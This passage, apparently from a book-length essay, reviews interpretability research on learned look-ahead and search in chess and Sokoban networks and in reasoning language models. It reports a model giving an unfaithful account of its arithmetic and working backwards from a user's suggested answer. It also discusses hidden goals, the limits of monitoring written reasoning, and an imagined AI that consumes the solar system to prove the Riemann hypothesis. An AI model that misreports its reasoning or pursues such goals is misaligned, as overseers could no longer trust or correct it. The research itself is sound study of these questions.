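The researchers used a probe to test whether the network represents the third move. A probe is a small separate model trained to read one particular fact from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new positions, the activations must contain that fact in an easily extracted form. This probe predicted the square where the third move would land, which is h4 in the example. It was right in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent when trained on a copy of the network with random parameters. The 92 per cent figure applies only to puzzles that have one clear best line and that the network solves.

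A probe can't show that the network makes any use of what the probe finds. For that, Jenner and colleagues turned to activation patching, which works like this:

1. Change one detail of the board so that the winning move no longer works, run the network on this altered board, and save its activations.
2. Run the network on the original board, but at one layer replace the activations of a single square with the saved ones.
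3. See how far the probability of the winning move falls. A large fall means that the network was relying on something stored at that square and layer.

In the example, patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, as expected, since it was the only square that had been altered. In the middle layers the largest effect came from patching h4, although the rook would not get there until the third move. In the late layers it came from patching g6, where the knight was about to land. Over the whole set, patching the third move's square at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the winning move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most sensitive of the remaining squares was equivalent to cutting it only to about 37 per cent.

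The network's 360 attention heads carry information between squares. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's, from h4 to g6 in the example. Jenner and colleagues cut this link, a single number out of about 1.5 million. In more than a tenth of puzzles, this did at least enough damage to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18. Other heads follow the movements of a particular piece, so that a "rook head" connects squares a rook could travel between. Stopping these heads from carrying information out of the third move's square did at least that much damage in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. The network apparently uses them to work out what the piece would do once it arrived.

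This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it, at least in difficult tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares lines of play.

### Further ahead, and along more than one line

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the experiments for the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves. The probes became less accurate with distance and did poorly on the seventh move, though still better than on an untrained network. The head that linked h4 to g6 also carried information back from later moves when the same pattern of captures occurred further along the line, which suggests a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance. The mechanism responds most strongly when the opponent captures on the square a piece has just moved to, as in the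 knight sacrifice, and weakly or not at all in some other kinds of puzzle.

Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which the network was about evenly divided between two good first moves, A and B. Patching the square of the third move in line B often made the network more likely to play A, and vice versa. This comes close to the direct test for a learned optimizer, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares the two moves than it seems, because the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so anything that lowers B's probability raises A's. The experiment does show that the score of each first move depends partly on that move's own continuation.

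*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a newer Leela network runs these evaluations in parallel. Lin, Jin and colleagues broke the network's computation into many simpler features and identified the hundred that most affected each of its top two moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7 per cent of their features, and less than 2 per cent when the network strongly favoured one move. Disabling a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move.

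There is some evidence that the network compares several lines, in the sense that it scores several moves, partly by what would follow, and plays the one that scores highest. There is no evidence that it explores a tree. A* and Monte Carlo tree search use what they find on one line to decide which line to examine next, and neither Cruz nor Lin and colleagues found the network doing this. Cruz adds that the experiments can't settle whether even the look-ahead is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

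Lin and colleagues found that the network solved 99.6 per cent of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, 89.0 per cent with a mate in three and 70.7 per cent with a mate in five. A limited look-ahead would produce this decline, but so would a large stock of patterns, because long mates are rarer. The failures on one-move mates are harder to reconcile with search, because a program that tried each move and checked for checkmate would never miss one. In one position, White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns, which had no apparent part in the mate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7 per cent.

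Each layer also does not simply look one move further ahead than the last. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes the player's rating as an input. Raising the rating from 700 to 2,500 shifted the computation behind a move towards later layers, by nearly 0.9 of a layer for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen together. If the network used the later layers to look further ahead, the shift should have been larger for longer mates, but Litman found no clear difference between mates in one, two and three.

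### Right answers that later layers discard

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) traced, layer by layer, how the Leela network used by Jenner and colleagues arrives at a move. Their method, the logit lens, applies the network's final step to the activations of an earlier layer, which shows the move the network would play if it stopped there. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the top-ranked moves were queen moves and then captures in the early layers, checks by the ninth layer, and a quiet rook move at the twelfth. The correct move, a knight sacrifice, ranked first only at the end. Playing strength also rises unevenly across the layers. The rating stays around 1,000 between layers 5 and 10, and the last three layers add more than 1,100 points.

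Those last layers sometimes replace a winning move with a worse one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layor ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Probes could read out the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, and patching its square still affected the winning move. But the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a bias towards safe moves, and tested this by adjusting activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. Leela's actual tree search favoured the winning move in 99.4 per cent of the same puzzles.

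The preference for safe moves isn't simply a defect, since winning sacrifices are common in puzzles but rare in ordinary games. On a general set of puzzles, the adjustment added 519 correct solutions and lost 129. Miłosz and colleagues found that a newer Leela network ranked the right move second in 71 per cent of the puzzles it failed. When they trained a copy on puzzles alone, it improved at tactics but lost about 260 rating points in games.

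This complicates the hope that researchers could predict what a system will do by finding a search inside its network. In the discarded puzzles, they could read off the winning line, but the network played a different move.

### Recognition in place of search

Newell and Simon left open how far recognition, with a chess master's 50,000 or so patterns, could replace search. In chess, recognition can replace much of the search, but searching still makes play much stronger. Ruoss and colleagues rated one Leela network at 2,292 without search and 2,858 with 400 simulations per move.

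The experiments on Leela also blur the distinction between recognition and search. A master recognises patterns in the pieces on the board, but Leela's network responds partly to positions that don't exist yet, such as one with a rook on h4. It works these out in a fixed number of steps, though, with no sign of going back to try another line. The engines that produced its training data also did much of the searching, whereas a master's patterns come from experience.

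A chess network that plays without search relies on what it learned in training, so it should be least reliable when the game is unfamiliar. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a chess transformer followed the rules even in positions very unlike its training data. It adapted its strategy less well than programs that search in variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting places. Against human opponents, however, it played Chess960 nearly as well as ordinary chess.

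On the remaining questions, these networks are closer to the lookup table than to A*. Their only actions are chess moves, and nobody has found a separate goal in them that a user could replace. Leela's network, however, seems to contain a partial model of what will happen, at least along some forcing lines. Sandmann and colleagues changed how much weight the network gave to danger, but it still played to win.

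## A Sokoban network that learned to plan

The chess experiments produced no evidence that Leela's network goes back to try another line when one fails. A much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban does something close to this backtracking, and researchers have traced much of the process to individual parts of the network.

### Pushes that can't be undone

In Sokoban the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull. In this small level, @ is the player, $ is a box and the dot is a target:

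```
#######
#     #
# @$ .#
#     #
#######
```

The player can solve the level by pushing the box right twice. If the player instead pushes it down from above, the box ends up against the bottom wall. The player can't get below it to push it back up, so that single wrong push makes the level impossible. The levels in the experiments have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area. Like STRIPS-style planning, Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete.

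Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 such levels by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The network gained points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level, and lost a little with every step. It had no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and carries over from one move to the next. Three layers update these numbers. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

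After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of levels that were not in its training set, compared with 84 per cent for a network with a built-in structure for simulating future moves. Another result drew more attention. The network solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels when Guez and colleagues made it wait for up to ten steps at the start, although the board did not change during the wait. A network with a simpler kind of memory did not improve with the extra steps.

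In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and found that it also delays without being forced to. Early in a level, it sometimes walks the player in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of these early circles. When the researchers retrained it with a "wait" action that had a smaller penalty than walking, it waited more and circled less. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network more time to compute. In levels that it could solve only after waiting, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

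### A plan drawn on the board

Extra time could help for reasons other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They guessed that it would store a plan square by square, and trained probes to read two facts about each square:

- whether the player will step onto it again, and if so from which direction
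- whether the player will push a box off it again, and if so in which direction

Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. For the four push directions, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Probes that used only the contents of the square scored 0.31 for one direction and zero for the other three. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next ten moves in order. Probes for such a list could use a whole layer but did only slightly better than probes that used the raw board, so the network seems to store its plan as directions attached to squares rather than as a list of moves.

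Reading the map after every tick shows how the plan forms. Arrows spread forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often in several places at once. In one level, the first plan took a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the only way to another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows moved to a longer route that left the corridor open. In another level, the plan at first sent two boxes to the same target, then redirected the box that could go to a different one.

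Another test used levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and a second box beside a target at the entrance. Pushing the second box straight onto its target seals the corridor. The network solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three waiting steps to reach that rate when it was fourteen squares long. A system that searches should show this pattern, because information about the far end has to travel back to the entrance before the first push.

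### Changing the route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses the map by building levels with a short route and a long one, then altering the network's memory while it played. They added the pattern the probe read as "never" to squares along the short route, and the pattern for the direction leading along the long route to the square where that route began. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with patterns from untrained probes.

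| Layer altered | Player takes long route | With untrained probe | Box takes long route | With untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Adding arrows could also make the network play better. The network failed 200 levels of the corridor type when it did not wait. Adding an arrow into the corridor, or one moving the nearby box aside, let it solve some of them without waiting. The added arrow supplied the conclusion the network would have reached with more time.

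These were handmade levels, and control was weaker on ordinary difficult ones. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction of a box push as intended in 49 per cent of attempts on those levels, and the player's direction in only 7 per cent. Attempts to redirect a box often failed when the push would have left it stuck. The figure for boxes rose to 82.5 per cent if success meant that any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box. In most cases, when the researchers stopped interfering, the network found a better route and followed it instead.

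### How paths grow and die back

A year later, many of the same researchers published *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which explained where the arrows come from and showed that the plan can be read without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and 59 of them hold pieces of paths. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Preventing these 59 channels from carrying information between moves cut the share of levels solved by 58 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 cut it by about 10 per cent.

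Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover the moves after that, so the network can store two pushes in different directions from the same square, one for now and one for later.

Paths grow by means of filters. A filter computes a new number for each square from the old numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. One filter for "box right" copies a high number one square to the right, which extends a path forwards from a box. Another copies it one square to the left, which extends a path backwards from a target. In an idealised corridor, with the box on square 1 and the target on square 7, the arrows would spread like this:

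```
square        1   2   3   4   5   6   7
              box                     target
first pass    >   .   .   .   .   >
second pass   >   >   .   .   >   >
third pass    >   >   >   >   >   >
```

Other filters pass the number to a channel for a different direction, which lets a path turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so a path normally goes straight for as long as it can. Walls and targets contribute negative numbers, which stop the path from continuing.

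The same filters also remove bad branches. In one large level, a path growing back from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and then ran into a second wall. The channel became strongly negative there, and the filters spread that negative value back along the branch. As the branch faded, the other branch from the junction grew stronger and met the path growing from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values near the second wall to be positive, the bad branch survived and the plan went straight through the wall. They repeated the test on many cases from 512 levels. Making the negative value positive preserved the neighbouring piece of path in 85 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 49 per cent in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

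If two good routes lead away from a box, the short-term channels for the different directions suppress one another on the box's square. The channel that is slightly stronger soon suppresses the other completely. Removing the connections between two such channels left both routes active.

### Comparison with bidirectional search

Bidirectional search is a classical method that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet, so each covers only half the distance. With three choices per step and a solution 20 moves long, a blind search in one direction must check about 3.5 billion sequences at the final depth, while two searches of ten moves must check about 118,000 between them.

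| Step | Classical bidirectional search | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | Lists the start state and the goal state | Marks squares beside boxes and targets |
| Extend | Picks one state and applies the operators | Extends many paths at once, about a square per layer |
| Reach a dead end | Takes another state from the list | Sends negative values back until another branch takes over |
| Join | Finds a state that both searches have reached | Two pieces of path meet |
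| Choose | Compares the costs of complete solutions | The stronger path suppresses its rivals |

The network and a classical program differ most in what they search through. For a classical program, a state is the position of the player and all four boxes, and an open eight-by-eight board has about 38 million such states. The network draws routes for separate boxes on a shared map of 64 squares. This takes far less computation, but routes that work separately may conflict. The network resolves many of these conflicts, as it did with the two boxes heading for one target, but not all of them. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which it tries endlessly to put two boxes on the same target, and they compare this to the Sussman anomaly, a block-stacking problem that early planners could not solve.

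### The goal and the value of a plan

The network's closest equivalent to the goal test in A* is the meeting of two paths. Some channels mark where the targets are, and backward paths grow from those squares, but the researchers did not identify a separate component that checks a finished plan. The network draws routes from boxes to targets even on boards with no player. If a wall disappears partway through a level and opens a shorter route, the network sometimes switches to it and sometimes keeps the old one. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and needing no further search, which would be a form of satisficing.

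It is less clear whether the network gives each plan a value. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such values and found none. They also found that the waiting time a level required was only weakly related to the number of states A* had to explore to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in the sense of comparing several plans and choosing the best. The 2025 paper instead treats the strength of a path as a rough value. This would explain why the 2024 study found no values, since the network compares directions on individual squares rather than scores for whole plans.

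The value the network assigns to a route does not directly account for length. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares still to fill in. The network chose the longer one, although every extra step reduces reward. When the longer route had three squares to fill in and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. Normally it chooses short routes only because they connect sooner.

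The 2025 paper concludes that the network is a learned optimizer under the 2019 definition. The evidence for search is strong, since the network produces alternative routes while it plays, drops those that fail and settles on one. It also has part of a predictive model, because its filters encode where a push will take a box and its negative values rule out pushes into walls. The evidence for an explicitly represented objective, which the definition also requires, is weaker because the network's preference for joining boxes to targets is spread across its filters and channels.

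For the same reason, it would be hard to give the network a different kind of goal. A user can move the targets on the board, and the network will plan for the new positions, much as A* accepts a new target pattern. But the interventions described here changed only the route to the goal. Making the network keep boxes away from targets would probably require changing many of its filters.

### One small network and one puzzle

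Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and filters in four more networks of the same design, trained separately, so the mechanism is not an accident of a single training run. In the network they studied most closely, the suppression between directions appeared within the first 1 per cent of training.

The original network accepts only boards of one size, but when Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final stage with a simple probe, the modified network solved some levels with three to four times the area of those in training. On zigzag levels it failed beyond 15 by 15 squares, because the signal faded as the path grew. Scaling up the weights that carry the plan forward, by a factor of 1.2, raised the limit to 25 by 25. Larger factors sometimes left the plan stuck in a loop.

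There is less evidence of planning in other designs. Bush and colleagues report signs of it in a network without a memory that carries over between moves, and in a similar network that plays a simplified Pac-Man. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan in a memoryless network, but the network had to compute the plan again at every move, and the plan did not improve as the level went on. They cannot explain how even the network they know best decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes its whole plan.

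Sokoban also suits this mechanism unusually well. Boxes and targets are obvious places to start a path from each end, and a filter that covers neighbouring squares fits a game in which everything moves one square at a time. The levels are randomly generated and a hasty move can make them unsolvable, much like the randomised mazes in which Vendrov expected search to emerge. Finding search here is therefore weak evidence about whether training also produces it in tasks where direct rules of thumb work well.

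## Language models that reason at length

The Sokoban network solved more levels when it had extra time before its first push. A language model can get extra time by writing. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers. The text it has written becomes input for later passes.

Search could therefore happen inside a forward pass, as look-ahead does in the chess networks, or in the model's written reasoning, where anyone can read it. An ordinary program could also do the searching by calling the model many times and selecting among the results.

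### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had guessed that it would write most of the line without a planned rhyme and choose one near the end.

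When they then suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended in the added word in 70 per cent of cases. The same kind of change at other positions had no effect. The planned word also influenced earlier words in the line, such as "like" in "like a starving rabbit". But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may often write without a plan.

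Open models plan less consistently. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words before it. A simple test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an". Switching off its features for "accountant" made that choice less likely. In couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time but seldom adapted the rest of the line to the rhyme.

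Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why a probe is not enough to settle the matter. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Replacing the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of Gemma-3-27B's completions, though they tested only five pairs of prompts. The same change had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which still drew the rhyme from the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it across 23 open models. The two results are compatible, since Ma and Rui could also steer Qwen and Llama by intervening on the rhyme word.

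A model that represents both "rabbit" and "habit" as candidate words, then writes a line towards one of them, is doing something slightly closer to search in the narrow sense. But nobody has shown that the model drafts a line for each word and compares the two lines.

### How many steps fit in one pass

Graph problems allow a more exact measurement, because an experimenter can set how far ahead the model has to look. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on networks of points joined by one-way links. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next point on a route between them. A simple kind of proof has the same form, since it is a route made of links such as "if Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded."

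The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but only when the training examples included enough long routes and offered no shortcuts. Saparov and colleagues then found that the network stores, for every point at once, a set of other points reachable from that point. Each layer merges overlapping sets, so routes can grow from two steps to four, then eight. This method searches the graph without a heuristic and runs for a fixed number of layers, whether or not the problem needs them all.

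The method became much harder to learn as the graphs grew. With eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero, and on graphs of a fixed size, larger models did not learn it more reliably. Letting the model write out a depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then goes back to try another, reduced the number of layers it needed, but the model still had trouble with larger graphs.

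Later work suggests that the main obstacle is training rather than the design of the network. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which points are connected in graphs up to 3^L steps across. It learns to do so only if most of its training graphs are within that limit. Otherwise, it learns a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that two layers are enough to carry out a written depth-first search, and that a network with k layers, where k is at least three, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead during the search, or 129 steps for ten layers.

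Trained models fall far short of this. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used graphs with several equal branches leading from one starting point:

```
1 → 5 → 2 → 6
1 → 8 → 3 → 9      start: 1, target: 9
```

The model receives the links in random order and has to name the first step, here 8, without writing anything else. Nothing near the start distinguishes 5 from 8, so it has to trace the whole route.

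Each model that the researchers trained was given branches of only one length, with no easier ones to learn from. A tiny transformer learned to search three steps, and the far larger GPT-4o learned five. GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model that the researchers could prompt but not train, reached seven with its written reasoning turned off. Models trained on five-step problems could sometimes solve problems of up to eight steps, but models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Evidently, models could carry out longer searches than they could learn by training on problems of that length. When Xu and colleagues let models write the route backwards from the target, the models solved twenty-step problems after only twenty training updates.

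### Learning to check and backtrack

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write out its working at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one. For the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek started from an ordinary language model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The reward depended on the final answer and on putting the working in the right place, but not on what the working contained.

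For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. Training compared each attempt's reward, r, with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

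A model is more likely to reach the right answer if it notices its mistakes, so this procedure rewards checking without anyone having to define it. As training went on, R1-Zero's reasoning became longer, and it checked its results and tried other approaches more often. In one solution, it had squared both sides of an equation twice and was rearranging the result when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the original equation. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

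It is uncertain how much of this the training created. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the work for *Nature*, told Science News that it was premature to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). He argued that if the right answer is already among the original model's fifteen or so most probable answers, training may simply move it to the top. DeepSeek's failed early attempts with smaller models partly support his argument, since those models' reasoning grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate.

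The original model's training data came from the internet, so it may also have included output from other companies' reasoning models. DeepSeek tested for this by training a small mathematics model released before the first reasoning model. It scored 22.3 per cent on the AIME, against 7.9 per cent for the standard version. The improvement therefore didn't require copied examples, though the result doesn't rule out Kambhampati's explanation.

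A language model that reasons at length is often searching in the narrow sense, because it proposes an approach, tests it, and drops it for another if it fails. The transcripts resemble the recordings of people thinking aloud that Newell and Simon studied. Unlike in a classical program, the same network produces the candidates and judges them, so a misunderstanding can affect both steps.

### Why tree search failed at DeepSeek

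DeepSeek had also tried to copy AlphaZero more directly, by using Monte Carlo tree search to find answers and then training on the results. The paper lists this among its unsuccessful attempts, and one of the two reasons it gives is the size of the search space. A Go player has at most 361 points where they can place a stone, whereas a language model chooses from roughly a hundred thousand tokens at every step. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each part of an answer, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions.

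The other problem was that DeepSeek couldn't train a network to evaluate partial answers the way AlphaZero's network evaluates unfinished games. A separate attempt to reward individual reasoning steps had similar trouble, because it is hard to tell where one step ends and whether it is correct.

DeepSeek found that tree search could still improve a language model's answers at run time if it started with a good evaluator. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built Monte Carlo tree search into the reinforcement learning of reasoning models.

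### Whether the working decides the answer

A model's account of its reasoning can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Inside the network, one group of features had estimated the total while another had determined that the last digit was 5. The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer.

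In another of their examples, the model wrote out its working before answering. The user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4. The researchers found that it had worked backwards from the user's suggestion to get 0.8. The cosine is about 0.76, so the correct answer was 3.

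There is more reason to trust a model's written reasoning when the problem is hard. If a model can trace only seven or eight links in one pass but solves a twenty-link problem when it writes out its steps, some of the computation must depend on the writing. Xu and colleagues regard their results as support for monitoring written reasoning as a safety measure. The argument holds for plans that need many dependent steps, but monitoring offers less protection against short plans, which may also be harmful.

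### Programs that sample and select

The simplest program around a model asks the same question many times and takes the most common answer. With DeepSeek-R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, this vote raised the AIME score from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90 per cent of the problems, so a perfect test for picking out correct answers would have scored slightly higher than the vote. Voting depends on good candidates, and the older GPT-4o rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent with 64 attempts.

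Formal mathematics provides an almost perfect test. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, uses an AlphaZero-style search to choose the steps of proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean determines which steps are allowed and when the proof is complete, much as the rules do in Go. DeepSeek lacked this clear feedback. Keller and Eisenmann put AlphaProof's performance at silver-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

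Language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary prose. Without a formal checker, they had a less exact test to guide them, but better knowledge and longer reasoning made up for this. People graded the finished proofs.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies sampling and selection to computer code. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Gestrin and Seipp used a similar loop to produce their planning heuristics. In a team of AI agents, one agent can also check what another has written. As in iterated amplification, copies of one model may share a mistake, so such a check is less independent than Lean's.

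A program can also use a language model purely as a heuristic. *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (Borro, Riddle and colleagues, 2025) does this for household tasks such as microwaving a piece of salmon. At each step, a program lists the actions possible in a simulated house with about 450 objects, and the model picks the most promising one. The program can't go back and try another branch. It completed 69 per cent of attempts when the model first drafted a rough plan and 41 per cent when it didn't. The best earlier system of this kind had completed 47 per cent. The model supplied common-sense knowledge that a classical planner lacks. A classical planner treats "key" and "object1" as equally meaningless labels, so it has no reason to expect a key to open a door.

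Borro and colleagues also summarise how language models compared with classical planners at the start of 2025. The planners were far better and much cheaper to run. The first reasoning models could solve small problems in tests such as PlanBench, which includes block-stacking tasks like those that troubled STRIPS. They had difficulty when the problems grew longer or when the testers disguised familiar objects and actions by renaming them. The difficulty with renaming suggests that the models relied on remembered patterns, because renaming makes no difference to a planner. Those results describe the models of 2024, and much stronger reasoning models have appeared since.

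### Steady errors and scattered errors

If a language model were a powerful search with a wrong goal, its mistakes should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes average out to the right result.

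On coding tasks, the score for each attempt records which automatic tests the model's program passed. For a single test the measure works out like this:

| Attempts that pass | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that were longer than usual for that question were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less, on the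 hardest.

In a further experiment relevant to learned optimizers, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

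Error-incoherence is hard to compare between models because, in the table, it equals the pass rate. A model that improves from 10 to 90 per cent therefore becomes nine times as "incoherent". A better model may score as more incoherent because more of its failures are near misses. This can't explain the difference between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

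Scattered results probably do not rule out a steady goal either. A chess player who wants to win may choose different openings in different games, and a model with a hidden goal might act on it only occasionally. The benchmarks were very unlikely to reveal such a goal, because the answers they counted as right were also the ones training had rewarded. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve.

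The programs around models will probably also change the balance between scattered and consistent errors. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. Voting, checking and selection remove scattered errors but leave any error that the model makes every time or that the test fails to detect. Averaging is harder when a model acts in the world, since it usually can't undo an action and try again. Even so, a system built from inconsistent parts may behave more consistently than any of them.

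### The five questions at each level

| | Inside one pass | Written working | Program around the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares candidates at run time | A few, at most | Often | Yes |
| Separate goal or test | None found | Goal in the prompt, same network judges | Often, such as a proof checker |
| Predictive model | Partial | The network's knowledge, applied step by step | The same, plus simulators or running the code |
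| Range of candidates | The next few words or steps | Anything the model can describe | Whatever the program lets it try |
| New goal without retraining | By changing the prompt | By changing the prompt | By changing the prompt and the test |

Reasoning models differ from the earlier cases most in the range of candidates they can consider. AlphaZero could consider only legal moves, while a reasoning model can write about emails, purchases, computer code or its own off switch. It can describe a plan without being able to carry it out, so what it can do depends largely on the tools its developers connect to it.

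A user can change a reasoning model's goal as easily as the goal in A*, by typing in a new one. But as with AlphaZero, training also guides the search. It affects which approaches the model tries and when it accepts an answer, and these effects remain when the prompt changes. AlphaProof is closer to the classical arrangement, because Lean rejects a faulty proof whatever the network has learned.

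## The Riemann hypothesis as imagined catastrophe and as actual proof

AlphaProof used Lean to check its answers to competition problems. In November 2026 a mathematician and a language model used Lean for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Writers on AI risk had long imagined a machine that destroys humanity while working on this problem.

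### The imagined machine

The scenario probably comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Nobody knows how much computing the proof will take, so Minsky's machine keeps building computers until it has used up the Earth. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), an early design for a benevolent AI, discusses a version in which the machine converts the whole solar system into computers and kills everyone in the process. In one variant, the machine at first aims to help people and takes on the proof only as a subgoal, which then displaces the original aim.

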